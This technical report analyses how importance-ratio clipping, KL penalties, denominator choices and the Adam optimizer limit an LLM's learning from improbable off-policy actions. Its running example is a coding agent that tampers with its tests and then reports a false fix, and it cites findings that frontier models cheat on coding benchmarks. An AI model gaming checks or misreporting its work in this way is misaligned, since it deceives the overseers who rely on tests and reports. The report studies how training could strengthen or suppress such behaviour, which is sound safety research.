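# How importance-ratio clipping and KL penalties limit learning from improbable off-policy actions

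## Background: how a model is updated from actions it did not choose

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring text and making the high-scoring text more probable. In the standard setup, the model being trained writes all of that text, but developers often also train on a stronger model's solutions, human demonstrations, or text that an older copy of the model wrote some updates ago. Such data can contain steps that the current model would almost never take. These steps may be unusual only in style, such as an unfamiliar way of laying out an equation, or they may be behavior that developers want to keep rare, such as a coding model tampering with the tests meant to check its work.

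Training algorithms limit how far a batch of data can move the model, mainly through importance ratios, clipping and KL penalties. Engineers built these devices to keep training stable. We need some definitions to determine whether they also protect a rare behavior from outside data.

### Policies, actions and advantages

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes this in the usual reinforcement learning terms. The state s is the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. The policy π is the model itself, which assigns each possible next token a probability π(a|s). Once the response is complete, a grader, such as a set of unit tests or an answer checker, gives it a reward R.

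Whether a reward is high or low depends on what is typical for the prompt. The advantage A therefore measures how much better an action or response scored than the average for its situation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of 16 gets reward 1 and the rest get 0, the successful response has an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a bad step in a successful response gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

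The policy gradient turns advantages into a change in the model's parameters. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the common estimator as

g = average over the batch of A · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of action a fastest. The update moves the parameters in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. The formula holds only when the current policy produced the batch, in which case the data is called on-policy. Data from any other source, such as an older copy of the model, another model or a person, is off-policy, and that source is called the behavior policy, written μ.

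### The PPO objective and the KL penalty

Sampling text is expensive, so developers like to take several update steps on each batch. After the first step the batch is already slightly off-policy, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the plain policy gradient often changed the policy destructively. Their remedy, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares the current policy with a snapshot saved at the start of the round. The comparison is the importance ratio, r = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s), and PPO maximizes the batch average of

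min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

The clip function replaces r with the nearer bound when r lies outside the interval. With the common choice ε = 0.2, the bounds are 0.8 and 1.2. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, an action stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes the bound in the direction its advantage favors. Schulman and colleagues tested this objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts GRPO as a variant of PPO because it keeps the clipped loss and differs only in how it computes A.

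In PPO as first published, the snapshot policy and the behavior policy are the same. With outside data they differ, and an engineer has to choose which policy's probability to use as the denominator of r. For an improbable action, that choice can change r by several orders of magnitude.

The other main limit is a cost on distance from a reference model, which is a fixed model, usually the one that training started from. The objective becomes

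maximize E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over actions drawn from π, of ln(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability where the reference model had little. The weight β sets the price.

The use of KL penalties varies a good deal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats a KL term in the loss as part of standard GRPO. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with β = 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the anchor moved with the model. The KL penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested pulled toward the previous policy and had no fixed reference. Some recent recipes omit the KL term. Before asking whether a KL penalty protects some behavior, it helps to check whether the run has one and what it is anchored to.

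### Where off-policy data comes from

**Stale samples.** Large training systems generate text on some machines while others update the model, so the text comes from a version of the model that is a few updates old. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system run at NVIDIA with lags of about four to eight updates. A milder version of the problem occurs even without lag, because the sampling and training software compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters (*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey). Qi and colleagues found that the ratio between these probabilities is most erratic for low-probability tokens.

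A recent, similar version of the current policy sampled every stale token, so stale data seldom contains actions unlike those the current policy would take. A token that is improbable under the current policy appears in the data either because it was a rare draw, which happens about as often as its probability implies, or because recent updates have lowered its probability.

A model can be trained on traces, or complete worked responses, from another model. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines one trace from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 with seven of the trained model's own responses to each problem. Tokens that are improbable under the trained model are common in another model's traces. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) compares traces from an 8-billion-parameter teacher with those of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from the same model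 family, Qwen3. "Confident conflicts", places where the student puts most of its probability on one token but the trace has a different one, are common in the teacher's traces and rare in the student's own.

Those tokens are often spaces, line breaks, LaTeX symbols, digits and fragments of arithmetic. Most improbable tokens in an outside trace are therefore probably harmless notation, and a rule that uses only probabilities cannot distinguish an unusual line break from an unusual decision.

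The text that comes from outside the policy can also be very short. In *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a second model interrupts the policy's reasoning to insert corrections of at most 64 tokens. *MInTRL* notes that the policy may give these tokens extremely small probabilities, even though the policy wrote nearly everything around them.

Most evidence on how improbable human demonstrations are under a model comes from other kinds of human writing. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) scored professional short fiction under 28 models and found that its average negative log-probability was typically two to four times that of the models' own continuations. Its perplexity was roughly 3 to 9 times as high, so the typical human token had between a third and a ninth of the probability of the typical model token. The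 gaps were wider for instruction-tuned models than for their base versions.

The gap was larger in fiction than in more functional writing, so a demonstrated bug fix should be less improbable than a *New Yorker* story. The figures are also averages. The software gave exact probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Sui assigned a floor value to anything rarer, so the figures mostly don't capture the extreme tail, where restrained behavior would fall.

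Developers sometimes add a hint to the prompt, such as an outline of the solution, sample a response, and then train the model to give that response without the hint. The model generated the response itself, but the hint made its policy different from the one being trained. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) treats the hinted model as a separate behavior policy and puts its probabilities in the importance ratio's denominator, and *Beacon* (2026) does the same for visual reasoning. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that sampling with a hint and scoring without it behaves like an off-policy update and is markedly less stable when rewards are sparse.

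Hinted tokens can be arbitrarily improbable without the hint, because an instruction can make a model nearly certain to write what it would otherwise almost never write. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of changing the prompt's instructions about misbehavior between sampling and training. Models misbehaved less when the prompt discouraged misbehavior during sampling and permitted it during training, which is the method the paper proposes. Encouraging misbehavior during sampling and deleting the encouragement before the update strongly induced misbehavior, even with perfect labels. A model's own samples can evidently differ from its usual behavior as much as text from another source does.

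### Restrained behavior and the reach of sampling

In this report, restrained behavior means a model's tendency, learned from human text or later training, to give certain actions very low probability. The definition doesn't assume an inner rule or motive, so restraint has weakened if the probability of those actions rises, whatever the cause.

The running example in this report is a coding agent that has to repair a program that fails its tests, but can instead edit the tests so that the broken program passes. The assumed probability that it edits the tests is 0.000001, or one in a million. For simplicity, the edit counts as a single action, although in a real system it would span many tokens. Many real systems are much more likely to cheat than this agent. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), frontier models frequently cheated on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating.

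Suppose the grader gives full reward whenever the tests pass. On-policy training can still fail to reinforce the edit, because the policy gradient averages over sampled actions, and an action missing from the batch contributes nothing to it. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) makes the general point that reinforcement learning changes behavior in the states the current model visits. Chen and colleagues state it as a lemma: with a finite sampling budget, on-policy training behaves as if only responses probable enough to be sampled could earn reward.

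The lemma relies on a sharp threshold between responses that are sampled and responses that never are. In real sampling there is no such threshold, and whether a response ever appears depends on how many are drawn. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 responses each, about 5.3 million responses in all. If each response had offered one chance to make the edit, with a probability of one in a million, the run would have produced about five edits, with a 60% chance of none in the first thousand steps. At one in a billion, there would have been a 99.5% chance of no edits in the whole run.

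Researchers usually regard this as a defect, since it also keeps training from reinforcing useful behavior that is rarely sampled. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models before and after this kind of training and found that more questions lost a verified solution than gained one at the sampling budgets they used. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training for one objective can make successful behavior for a later objective too rare to sample and reinforce. The test edit likewise isn't directly reinforced if it is never sampled. But all actions share the same parameters, so rewarding a related action, such as loosening a configuration file, could still make the test edit more probable.

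Training on data from another source removes the protection that comes from the agent rarely sampling the edit itself. Suppose a trace from another source contains the edit, that source gave the edit probability 0.5, and the edit earns an advantage of +1. If one response in eight were such a trace, the proportion that Yan and colleagues used, a batch of 512 would contain 64 edits, compared with an expected 0.0005 or so under on-policy sampling. Only the limits inside the algorithm would then restrict how much the agent learns from the edit.

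### Barrier or delay

Suppose training continues round after round with the trace in every batch, and let p_k be the probability of the edit after round k, with p_0 = 0.000001. Two claims about how the limits affect p_k are easy to confuse.

With a barrier, the action's probability rises to a level that the algorithm's settings determine, perhaps 0.00001 or 0.01, and stays there however long training continues. If there is only a delay, the probability eventually passes 0.5, but a stricter setting might postpone this from round 50 to round 5,000.

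A delay longer than the planned run protects the behavior during that run, but extending the training or raising the learning rate enough would end the protection. A barrier would still protect the behavior after either change, provided that nobody changes the other settings or the reference model.

Short experiments can't easily distinguish the two claims, because an edit probability of 0.00001 after 50 rounds is consistent with both. Research on training stability also suggests caution, since problems can appear late. Hu and colleagues found that one common variant of their method collapsed only near update 1,200, and that another kept pace until about update 4,000, when its accuracy stopped improving.

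The formulas suggest that PPO's clipping may delay learning rather than block it, because PPO measures change from a snapshot that is updated every round. A KL penalty against a fixed reference model may block learning, because further training does not shift the optimum of the penalized objective, at least until someone replaces the reference model, as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 steps.

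## How the importance ratio shrinks updates toward improbable actions

The importance ratio scales the update from an off-policy action before clipping or a KL penalty affects it. A ratio of one in a million makes the update a millionth as large. Whether a training run applies such a small ratio depends on which probability the engineers put in the denominator.

### The update on one logit

A language model gives each possible next token a numerical score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

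π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Raising an action's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. The test edit in the running example has probability 0.000001, so its logit would have to rise by about 13.8, which is ln(1,000,000), for the agent to have a 50% chance of making the edit.

PPO's objective without clipping is r·A, and its gradient is r·A·∇ log π(a). Under a softmax, the derivative of log π(a) with respect to a's own logit is 1 − π(a). One sample of action a therefore changes its logit by

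r · A · (1 − π(a))

times the learning rate. The logit of every other action b changes by −r·A·π(b), so the actions that were most likely before the update lose the most.

The factor 1 − π(a) shrinks updates only for actions that the model already takes almost every time. For the test edit, the factor is 0.999999, so with an advantage of +1, the update to the edit's logit is almost exactly r.

### Why the source's probability cancels

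Suppose the behavior policy μ takes action a with probability μ(a), and engineers put that same probability in the denominator. The action's average contribution to the update is its frequency times its weighted gradient:

μ(a) · [π(a) / μ(a)] · A(a) · ∇ log π(a) = π(a) · A(a) · ∇ log π(a)

Weighting each action by the importance ratio cancels the source's probability, so the gradient is, on average, the one the model would have received from its own samples. This only requires that the source has some chance of taking each action the current policy might take.

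If a source makes the test edit half the time, each occurrence has a weight of 0.000002. If it makes the edit one time in a hundred, the weight is 0.0001. The agent itself makes the edit one time in a million, with a weight of 1. Frequency times weight is 0.000001 in all three cases. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that when advantages average zero, the logit of action a moves at a total rate of π(a)·A(a), including the contributions from all the other actions.

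With exact correction, the current policy thus learns no more from an outside trace, on average, than it would from its own sampling. Learning from its own samples depends more on luck, however. Over the first thousand steps of a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, on-policy sampling will probably produce no edit, but if it does produce one, the policy gets at least one full-sized update. Corrected outside data spreads the same expected total weight, about 0.5, over many tiny, regular updates.

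The cancellation depends on how often the action appears in the data after any filtering. Yan and colleagues, for example, discarded traces with wrong answers before training. If developers kept only the traces that contained the test edit, the exact denominator would be 1, even though the source gave the edit a probability of 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 instead would double the edit's expected weight, which is a small error compared with a correction of about a million.

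The ratio compares an action's probability under two policies, so rarity alone doesn't shrink the update. If the source made the edit less often than the current agent did, the ratio would exceed 1. In the running example, the ratio shrinks the update because the source is far more likely than the agent to edit the tests.

An experiment in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) shows that the factor π(a) affects learning even without sampling noise. A network guessed the digits in handwritten images and was told only whether each guess was right. The expected policy gradient weights each image by the probability that the network already gives the right digit, whereas supervised training on the labels weights all images equally. Drawing more guesses per image reduced the noise, but the error leveled off at that of the exact policy gradient. Osband's modified update, which gives relatively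 more weight to the hard images, reached a lower error.

### Four choices of denominator

Engineers often can't use the source's true probability. Human writers don't supply one, and public collections of model-written traces often omit it. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) notes that importance sampling and PPO-style clipping both require the behavior policy's log-probabilities. Training methods therefore substitute something else. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the updates of many methods in one form:

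mask × (1 / denominator) × advantage × ∇π(a)

The mask is 0 for tokens that clipping removes and 1 for the rest. Because ∇π(a) equals π(a)·∇ log π(a), dividing ∇π(a) by the denominator gives the ordinary importance ratio, π(a) over the denominator, multiplied by ∇ log π(a). Supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of demonstrated text, fits this form with the current policy as the denominator, so its ratio is always 1.

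The table applies the four choices to the test edit, which has a probability of 0.000001 under the agent, a probability of 0.5 under the source, and an advantage of +1.

| Denominator | Its value | Weight on the edit | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's true probability | 0.5 | 0.000002 | Exact importance sampling |
| A constant | 1 | 0.000001 | Several methods that mix in outside traces |
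| The snapshot policy | 0.000001 | 1 at the first step | PPO and GRPO |
| The current policy (no ratio) | 0.000001 | 1 at every step | Supervised fine-tuning |

Using the constant amounts to assuming that the source gave every token a probability of 1. Lv and colleagues point out that this biases the gradient. For an action that appears in the data, the bias can only make the weight smaller, since no true probability exceeds 1. Using the snapshot policy's probability in the denominator instead makes the edit's weight 500,000 times too large. In a batch with 64 copies of the edit, the total weight is 64 with the snapshot policy's probability and 0.000128 with the source's true probability.

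The same algorithm can give the edit very different weights. A GRPO run gives it a weight of 1 if the run divides by the snapshot policy's probability, but one in a million if it divides by 1, as Yan and colleagues do for outside traces. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, held constant during differentiation. This method needs no reward model or samples from the policy, but it also gives the edit a weight of one in a million.

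They arrive at this by rewriting fine-tuning as if the model had sampled the demonstration itself. Each demonstrated action then has a weight of 1/π(a), which is one million for the edit, and they blame this weight for unstable training and poor generalization. The weight offsets how rarely the model would have sampled the edit, so a single demonstration still moves the edit's logit by at most the learning rate.

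Training without the weight on 100,000 worked solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for ordinary fine-tuning. *GFT* (2026) makes a similar correction only for tokens whose probability is below a chosen threshold, and leaves the gradient of the others unchanged. The test edit's probability would be below any reasonable threshold.

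A rule that developers adopted to improve mathematics scores would therefore slow the learning of unwanted actions and useful unfamiliar steps equally. Yan and colleagues observed the slower learning of useful steps when the ratio's denominator was set to 1. Training reinforced the off-policy tokens that were already likely under their model, but not the improbable ones.

In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning on expert data with and without the importance ratio, setting the ratio's denominator to 1. They tracked entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over possible tokens. Entropy rose sharply without the ratio, which they interpret as outside data disrupting the model's established patterns. With the ratio, entropy fell well below its level in ordinary reinforcement learning because the model mostly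 became more confident in what it already did.

A separate test of plain fine-tuning fits the first result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell during the first few epochs of fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, rose above its starting level, and then slipped slightly. Entropy and accuracy describe the model as a whole, so these experiments show the direction of the effect but don't measure it for any particular rare action.

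### How long the edit stays rare

The ratio's effect compounds over a run because the edit's weight depends on a probability that training changes. Suppose that, in a single situation, only the edit's logit moves, its advantage stays at +1, and the learning rate is 1. Let p be the edit's current probability.

Without an importance ratio, each demonstration raises the edit's logit by 1 − p, which is almost 1 while the edit's probability p is small. If p starts at one in a million, the logit has to rise by about ln(1/p), so the edit reaches a probability of one half after about 14 steps. With exact correction, the expected rise per step is p(1 − p), or about 0.000001 at the start, and reaching one half takes roughly 1/p steps, or a million. Starting at one in a billion would increase these counts to about 21 steps without the ratio and a billion with exact correction. Dividing the learning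 rate by 100 makes both counts 100 times as large, so the relative difference stays the same.

Without a ratio, the edit's probability grows by a factor of about 2.7 at every step. With exact correction, it only doubles in the first half a million steps. It reaches one in 10,000 after 990,000 steps, then rises to one half in the last 10,000 or so. A developer who measured the edit at regular intervals would see almost no change until shortly before it became common.

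In this model, exact correction therefore only delays learning, though for a very long time. If each unit step were one training step, the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run would raise the edit's probability p from 0.000001 to about 0.00000101. The number of steps remaining is always about 1/p, so anything else that raises p reduces it in proportion. If training on related actions raised p to one in a thousand through shared parameters, only about a thousand steps would remain.

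Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove a related result about unlearning. In a single situation with two actions, they apply n updates in favor of the first action and count the opposite updates needed to return to the start. The exact policy gradient needs more than n. The cross-entropy update, which has the same form as supervised fine-tuning, needs at most 2 + ln(1 + 2n) when the learning rate is 1. A million fine-tuning steps in favor of leaving the tests alone could thus be undone by 16 steps in favor of editing them, because each further step in the same direction adds less to the logit.

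Competition between actions can make the policy gradient even slower. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions in which the best one starts at a probability of 1%. The policy first shifts toward the second-best action, and the best one becomes even rarer. The policy takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best action, compared with about 100 if we estimate the time as 1/p. If the starting probabilities of the best and second-best actions are swapped, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations.

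The coding agent's honest repairs could compete with the edit in a similar way. If they earn the same reward, the edit's advantage falls toward zero as the agent learns to make them, and the pressure to learn the edit disappears. That protection comes from the reward and the agent's skill, so it would be weakest on tasks the agent can't solve honestly.

Mei and Osband simulated the same three-action example with a modified update that gives little weight to improbable actions with negative advantages, and the policy escaped much faster. They also prove a bound, which they describe as logarithmic, on the escape time for a version that discards every action with a negative advantage. The bound applies only if the best action starts with a large enough share of the probability outside the dominant action, which it doesn't in the three-action example. The bound includes the logarithm of the ratio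 between two starting probabilities, but it is also divided by the total probability that starts outside the dominant action. In a two-action version of the running example, that total is 0.000001, so the bound still exceeds a million steps. Their method reweights sampled actions, but an improbable action still contributes in proportion to how often the model samples it.

These step counts come from a toy model and don't predict the length of a real run, because a language model shares its parameters among all situations, outside traces may contain the edit only occasionally, and a response has many tokens. Exact correction for a whole response multiplies the ratios of all its tokens, but engineers usually use per-token or truncated ratios instead.

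### Why rare tokens can still have the largest gradients

In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that improbable tokens dominate the updates when language models are trained with GRPO. This seems to contradict the account above.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. They sorted the sampled tokens into four bands by probability and measured each band's gradients over ten batches. Tokens with probabilities below 0.25 had the largest gradients. Updating on those tokens alone changed the model in nearly the same pattern as updating on all tokens. It also changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating on the tokens above 0.75 did.

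The factor 1 − π(a) in the logit update explains this. Yang and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about the network, the size of one sampled token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of |w|·(1 − π), where w is the token's weight. In their on-policy setup the ratio stays near 1, so w is roughly the advantage. Their result applies to tokens already sampled. A token's expected contribution also depends on how often the model samples it, as the table shows for an advantage of +1.

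| Token's probability | Update on its logit when sampled | Average update per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Improbable tokens can together dominate a batch, even though any particular one, such as the token that begins a test edit, rarely appears. A batch has hundreds of thousands of positions, and at each one the model could sample any of a large number of improbable tokens. Osband describes a related effect in which a rare failed action distorts a single update even though the policy already avoids that action. Within one situation, this distortion is sampling noise and fades as the batch grows.

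The finding matters more for outside data that lacks a proper ratio. In the training procedure Yang and colleagues describe, the software records each token's "old" probability under the current model just before the update, so an outside trace passed through the same software would start with a ratio of 1 at every token. The test edit would then combine the large gradient of a rare token with the high frequency of a common one.

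Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each advantage by α·π(a) + 1 − α, with α = 0.3 for the puzzles and 0.1 for mathematics. Low-Probability Token Isolation, or Lopti, updates on improbable tokens first and probable ones second, so that the second update can correct side effects of the first. On the puzzles, Advantage Reweighting improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 35.9% over plain GRPO, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. On mathematics, the gains were about one point, and combining the methods added nothing.

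Reversing the order of Lopti's updates gave worse results than plain GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth epoch. Performance also dropped considerably when the researchers left likely tokens out of the updates.

Neither remedy would do much to keep the test edit rare. With α = 0.3, reweighting reduces the edit's weight from 1 to about 0.7, which would lengthen the 14-step wait to about 20. Lopti changes the order of the updates but not the edit's weight. Both methods are designed to help the model learn common tokens, which requires far less suppression than an exact ratio would apply to the edit.

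In the same experiments, tokens with probabilities above 0.75 changed substantially when the update included only other tokens, so a token's probability can change even when its own samples contribute nothing. No importance ratio on those samples can prevent this. A ratio of 0.000002 on the edit limits what the agent learns from the edit itself, but the rest of the batch can still change the edit's probability.

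### Whether the Adam optimizer undoes the shrinkage

So far each parameter has moved in proportion to its gradient, as it does under stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. Leaving out weight decay, the step is the learning rate times

m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient that a parameter receives becomes a million times smaller, m and √v shrink by the same factor. The step hardly changes as long as √v remains well above ε.

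Suppose a parameter receives gradients only from the test edit, each of size 0.00001 before the ratio applies. The exact ratio reduces them to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Under SGD, the parameter's steps become 500,000 times smaller. Under Adam with the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸, they become only about 500 times smaller, and with ε = 10⁻¹⁵ they hardly shrink.

Developers have used the smaller setting. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on training a large reasoning model, describes gradients from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, most of them below 10⁻¹⁴. Its developers found that a popular training library's default settings could keep the run from converging, so they used ε = 10⁻¹⁵. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), updates to a 4.8-billion-parameter model became small once typical gradients had shrunk to about the default ε, and lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the result. *Scaling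 and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports the same sensitivity to ε in sparse autoencoders. A smaller ε lets a model learn from very small gradients, including those that an importance ratio is meant to shrink.

The protection remains in some cases even at the smaller setting, ε = 10⁻¹⁵. If the edit's gradient on the lone parameter is 10⁻¹⁴ before correction, which is closer to the typical size in *MiniMax-M1*, the ratio reduces it to far below ε and makes the steps about 45,000 times smaller.

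Adam also makes corrected outside data and the model's own samples affect training differently, even though their average gradients are equal, because its updates aren't proportional to the gradient. Suppose the lone parameter is trained with a negligible ε and the common averaging constants 0.9 and 0.999. One rare, full-sized gradient from the agent's own sample moves the parameter by a total of about 32 times the learning rate before the running average m fades. A tiny gradient that arrives at every step moves it by about one learning rate each time, or a million times the learning rate over a million steps. The small, regular gradients from corrected outside data could therefore have a much larger effect than the occasional on-policy sample.

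All of this assumes a parameter with no other signal, which is probably uncommon. Most weights in a language model receive gradients from nearly every token. When ordinary tokens contribute gradients of 0.00001 to the same parameter, they determine √v, and the edit's 2 × 10⁻¹¹ accounts for about two millionths of the step. A real test edit also consists of common tokens, such as file names and code, whose parameters receive gradients from other uses of those tokens. Parameters with no other signal are more likely to be in parts of a network that only some inputs use, such as a rarely selected expert in a mixture-of-experts model.

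*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant measurements. In reinforcement learning on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, AdamW changed about 9% of the parameters and SGD about 0.01%, but the two optimizers' average scores were nearly identical, at 69.5 and 70.0. The researchers attribute part of the difference in changed parameters to Adam's rescaling, as one would expect if Adam turns very small gradients into lasting changes.

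They also argue that the rescaling matters less in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning, because the standard deviation of √v across parameters was about 22 times smaller. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the values of √v were also lower in reinforcement learning, and Adam's effect depends on their relative differences. The range of 13 orders of magnitude in *MiniMax-M1* suggests that these differences can be very large.

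SGD has an advantage for developers who rely on the ratio to keep an action rare, because a smaller weight always produces a proportionally smaller step, apparently with little loss in performance. None of these experiments tracked an improbable off-policy action under both optimizers, so we don't know how much of the ratio's protection Adam removes in a full-sized model.

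## How approximate corrections distort updates over long responses

A trace that contains the test edit usually continues for hundreds or thousands of tokens afterward. Exact importance sampling corrects each of those tokens for everything that came before it. Engineers usually approximate this correction, and the approximations change which parts of an outside trace the model learns from.

### One ratio per token or a product of ratios

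A single token's ratio, π(a|s)/μ(a|s), corrects for how often the source chose that token once it had reached state s. It doesn't correct for how often the source reached s in the first place. The chance of reaching s is the product of the probabilities of all the earlier tokens. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, prove that the exact weight for the token at position t is therefore the product of all the ratios so far:

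w_t = r_1 · r_2 · … · r_t

Multiplying the ratios across the whole response also gives the right update on average. But the ratios after position t average 1, so including them only adds noise.

Even the shorter product is very noisy in a long response. If the ratios are independent and each has variance χ², the product of T of them has variance

(1 + χ²)^T − 1

Suppose χ² is 0.01, so that a typical ratio differs from 1 by about 0.1. The variance of the product of the ratios is then about 0.1 after 10 tokens, 1.7 after 100 and 21,000 after 1,000. The product still averages 1, but most long responses get a weight close to zero, and a few get very large weights that dominate the update.

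PPO and GRPO give each token its own ratio and ignore the ratios of earlier tokens. This keeps the variance low but biases the update, because it doesn't correct for differences in how often the current policy and the policy that generated the data reach each state. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO, gives every token in a response the geometric mean of that response's token ratios, which also biases the update.

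Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the product of the ratios up to position t and clipping it. The clipping bounds widen in proportion to √t because the logarithm of the product spreads at that rate. Their method scored higher on average than GRPO and GSPO on four mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen3 models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. The training data came from recent copies of the same model, so the ratios were probably much closer to 1 than they would be for an outside trace.

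### A three-token trace

Suppose an outside trace has three tokens. The first makes the test edit, the second runs the altered tests, and the third reports that the bug is fixed. The agent gives them probabilities of 0.000001, 0.9 and 0.9, and the source gave them 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Their importance ratios are 0.000002, 1 and 1.

| Correction | Weight on the edit | Weight on the second token | Weight on the third token |
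|---|---|---|---|
| Product over the whole response | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Product up to each token | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| One ratio per token (PPO, GRPO) | 0.000002 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean (GSPO) | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Exact correction gives the trace almost no weight because the agent would rarely get as far as writing the second and third tokens. Using one ratio per token gives those two tokens full weight, so the agent learns how to continue after a step it would almost never take. If the advantage is +1 and the learning rate is 1, the logit for each of these tokens rises by 0.1, compared with 0.0000002 under exact correction.

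GSPO's average offers less protection as the response gets longer. If the edit were the only unusual token among 1,000, every token would have a weight of about 0.987, including the edit. A real outside trace has more than one improbable token, which would lower the average.

Per-token ratios still limit what the agent learns about the continuation. Suppose that after making an edit, the agent would normally admit to it and has only a 1% chance of giving a misleading report, while the source had a 90% chance of giving that report. The report's ratio would be about 0.011, so the agent would mostly become more confident in what it would already do after an edit.

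If each state had its own parameters, updates on the second and third tokens would change only the states after the edit, so they would not directly affect the edit's probability. They could have a small indirect effect by making the edit more likely to be rewarded. The agent currently completes the last two tokens as the source did 81% of the time. If the edit were rewarded only when followed by those two tokens, and their probability rose to 1, its expected reward would grow by about 23%. The expected update toward the edit would still contain the factor 0.000001.

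The agent's behavior could change more when someone else has altered the tests, for example when a user edited them or when the agent takes over another agent's unfinished session. Training on the continuation could also change the probability of the edit, because a language model uses the same parameters in every state.

### Learning from borrowed prefixes

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, ran a close equivalent of this experiment. They gave a model the opening, or prefix, of a correct solution that it would have been very unlikely to write. They then trained only on the model's own continuations, which amounts to giving the prefix tokens a weight of zero. The main training set had 1,000 mathematics problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had almost no chance of solving even in 512 attempts.

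In one set of runs, the researchers trained the model only on problems with prefixes, then tested it without them. Accuracy rose first for prefixes about as long as those used in training, then for shorter ones, and eventually for problems with no prefix. When every training prefix was very long, transfer was slower, but accuracy on problems with no prefix had measurably improved after 800 steps. The researchers call this transfer back-generalization and note that it couldn't happen if each state had its own parameters.

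The model's opening steps therefore changed even though no update included them, and they sometimes moved away from the prefix's approach. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90% of the model's continuations used it at first. That share fell steadily during training, while an approach using a theorem of Dirichlet, which started in under 2% of responses, became more common. These shifts also appeared in the model's answers to the problem without a prefix, which suggests that the model learned what earned reward after the prefix, whether or not the prefix contained it.

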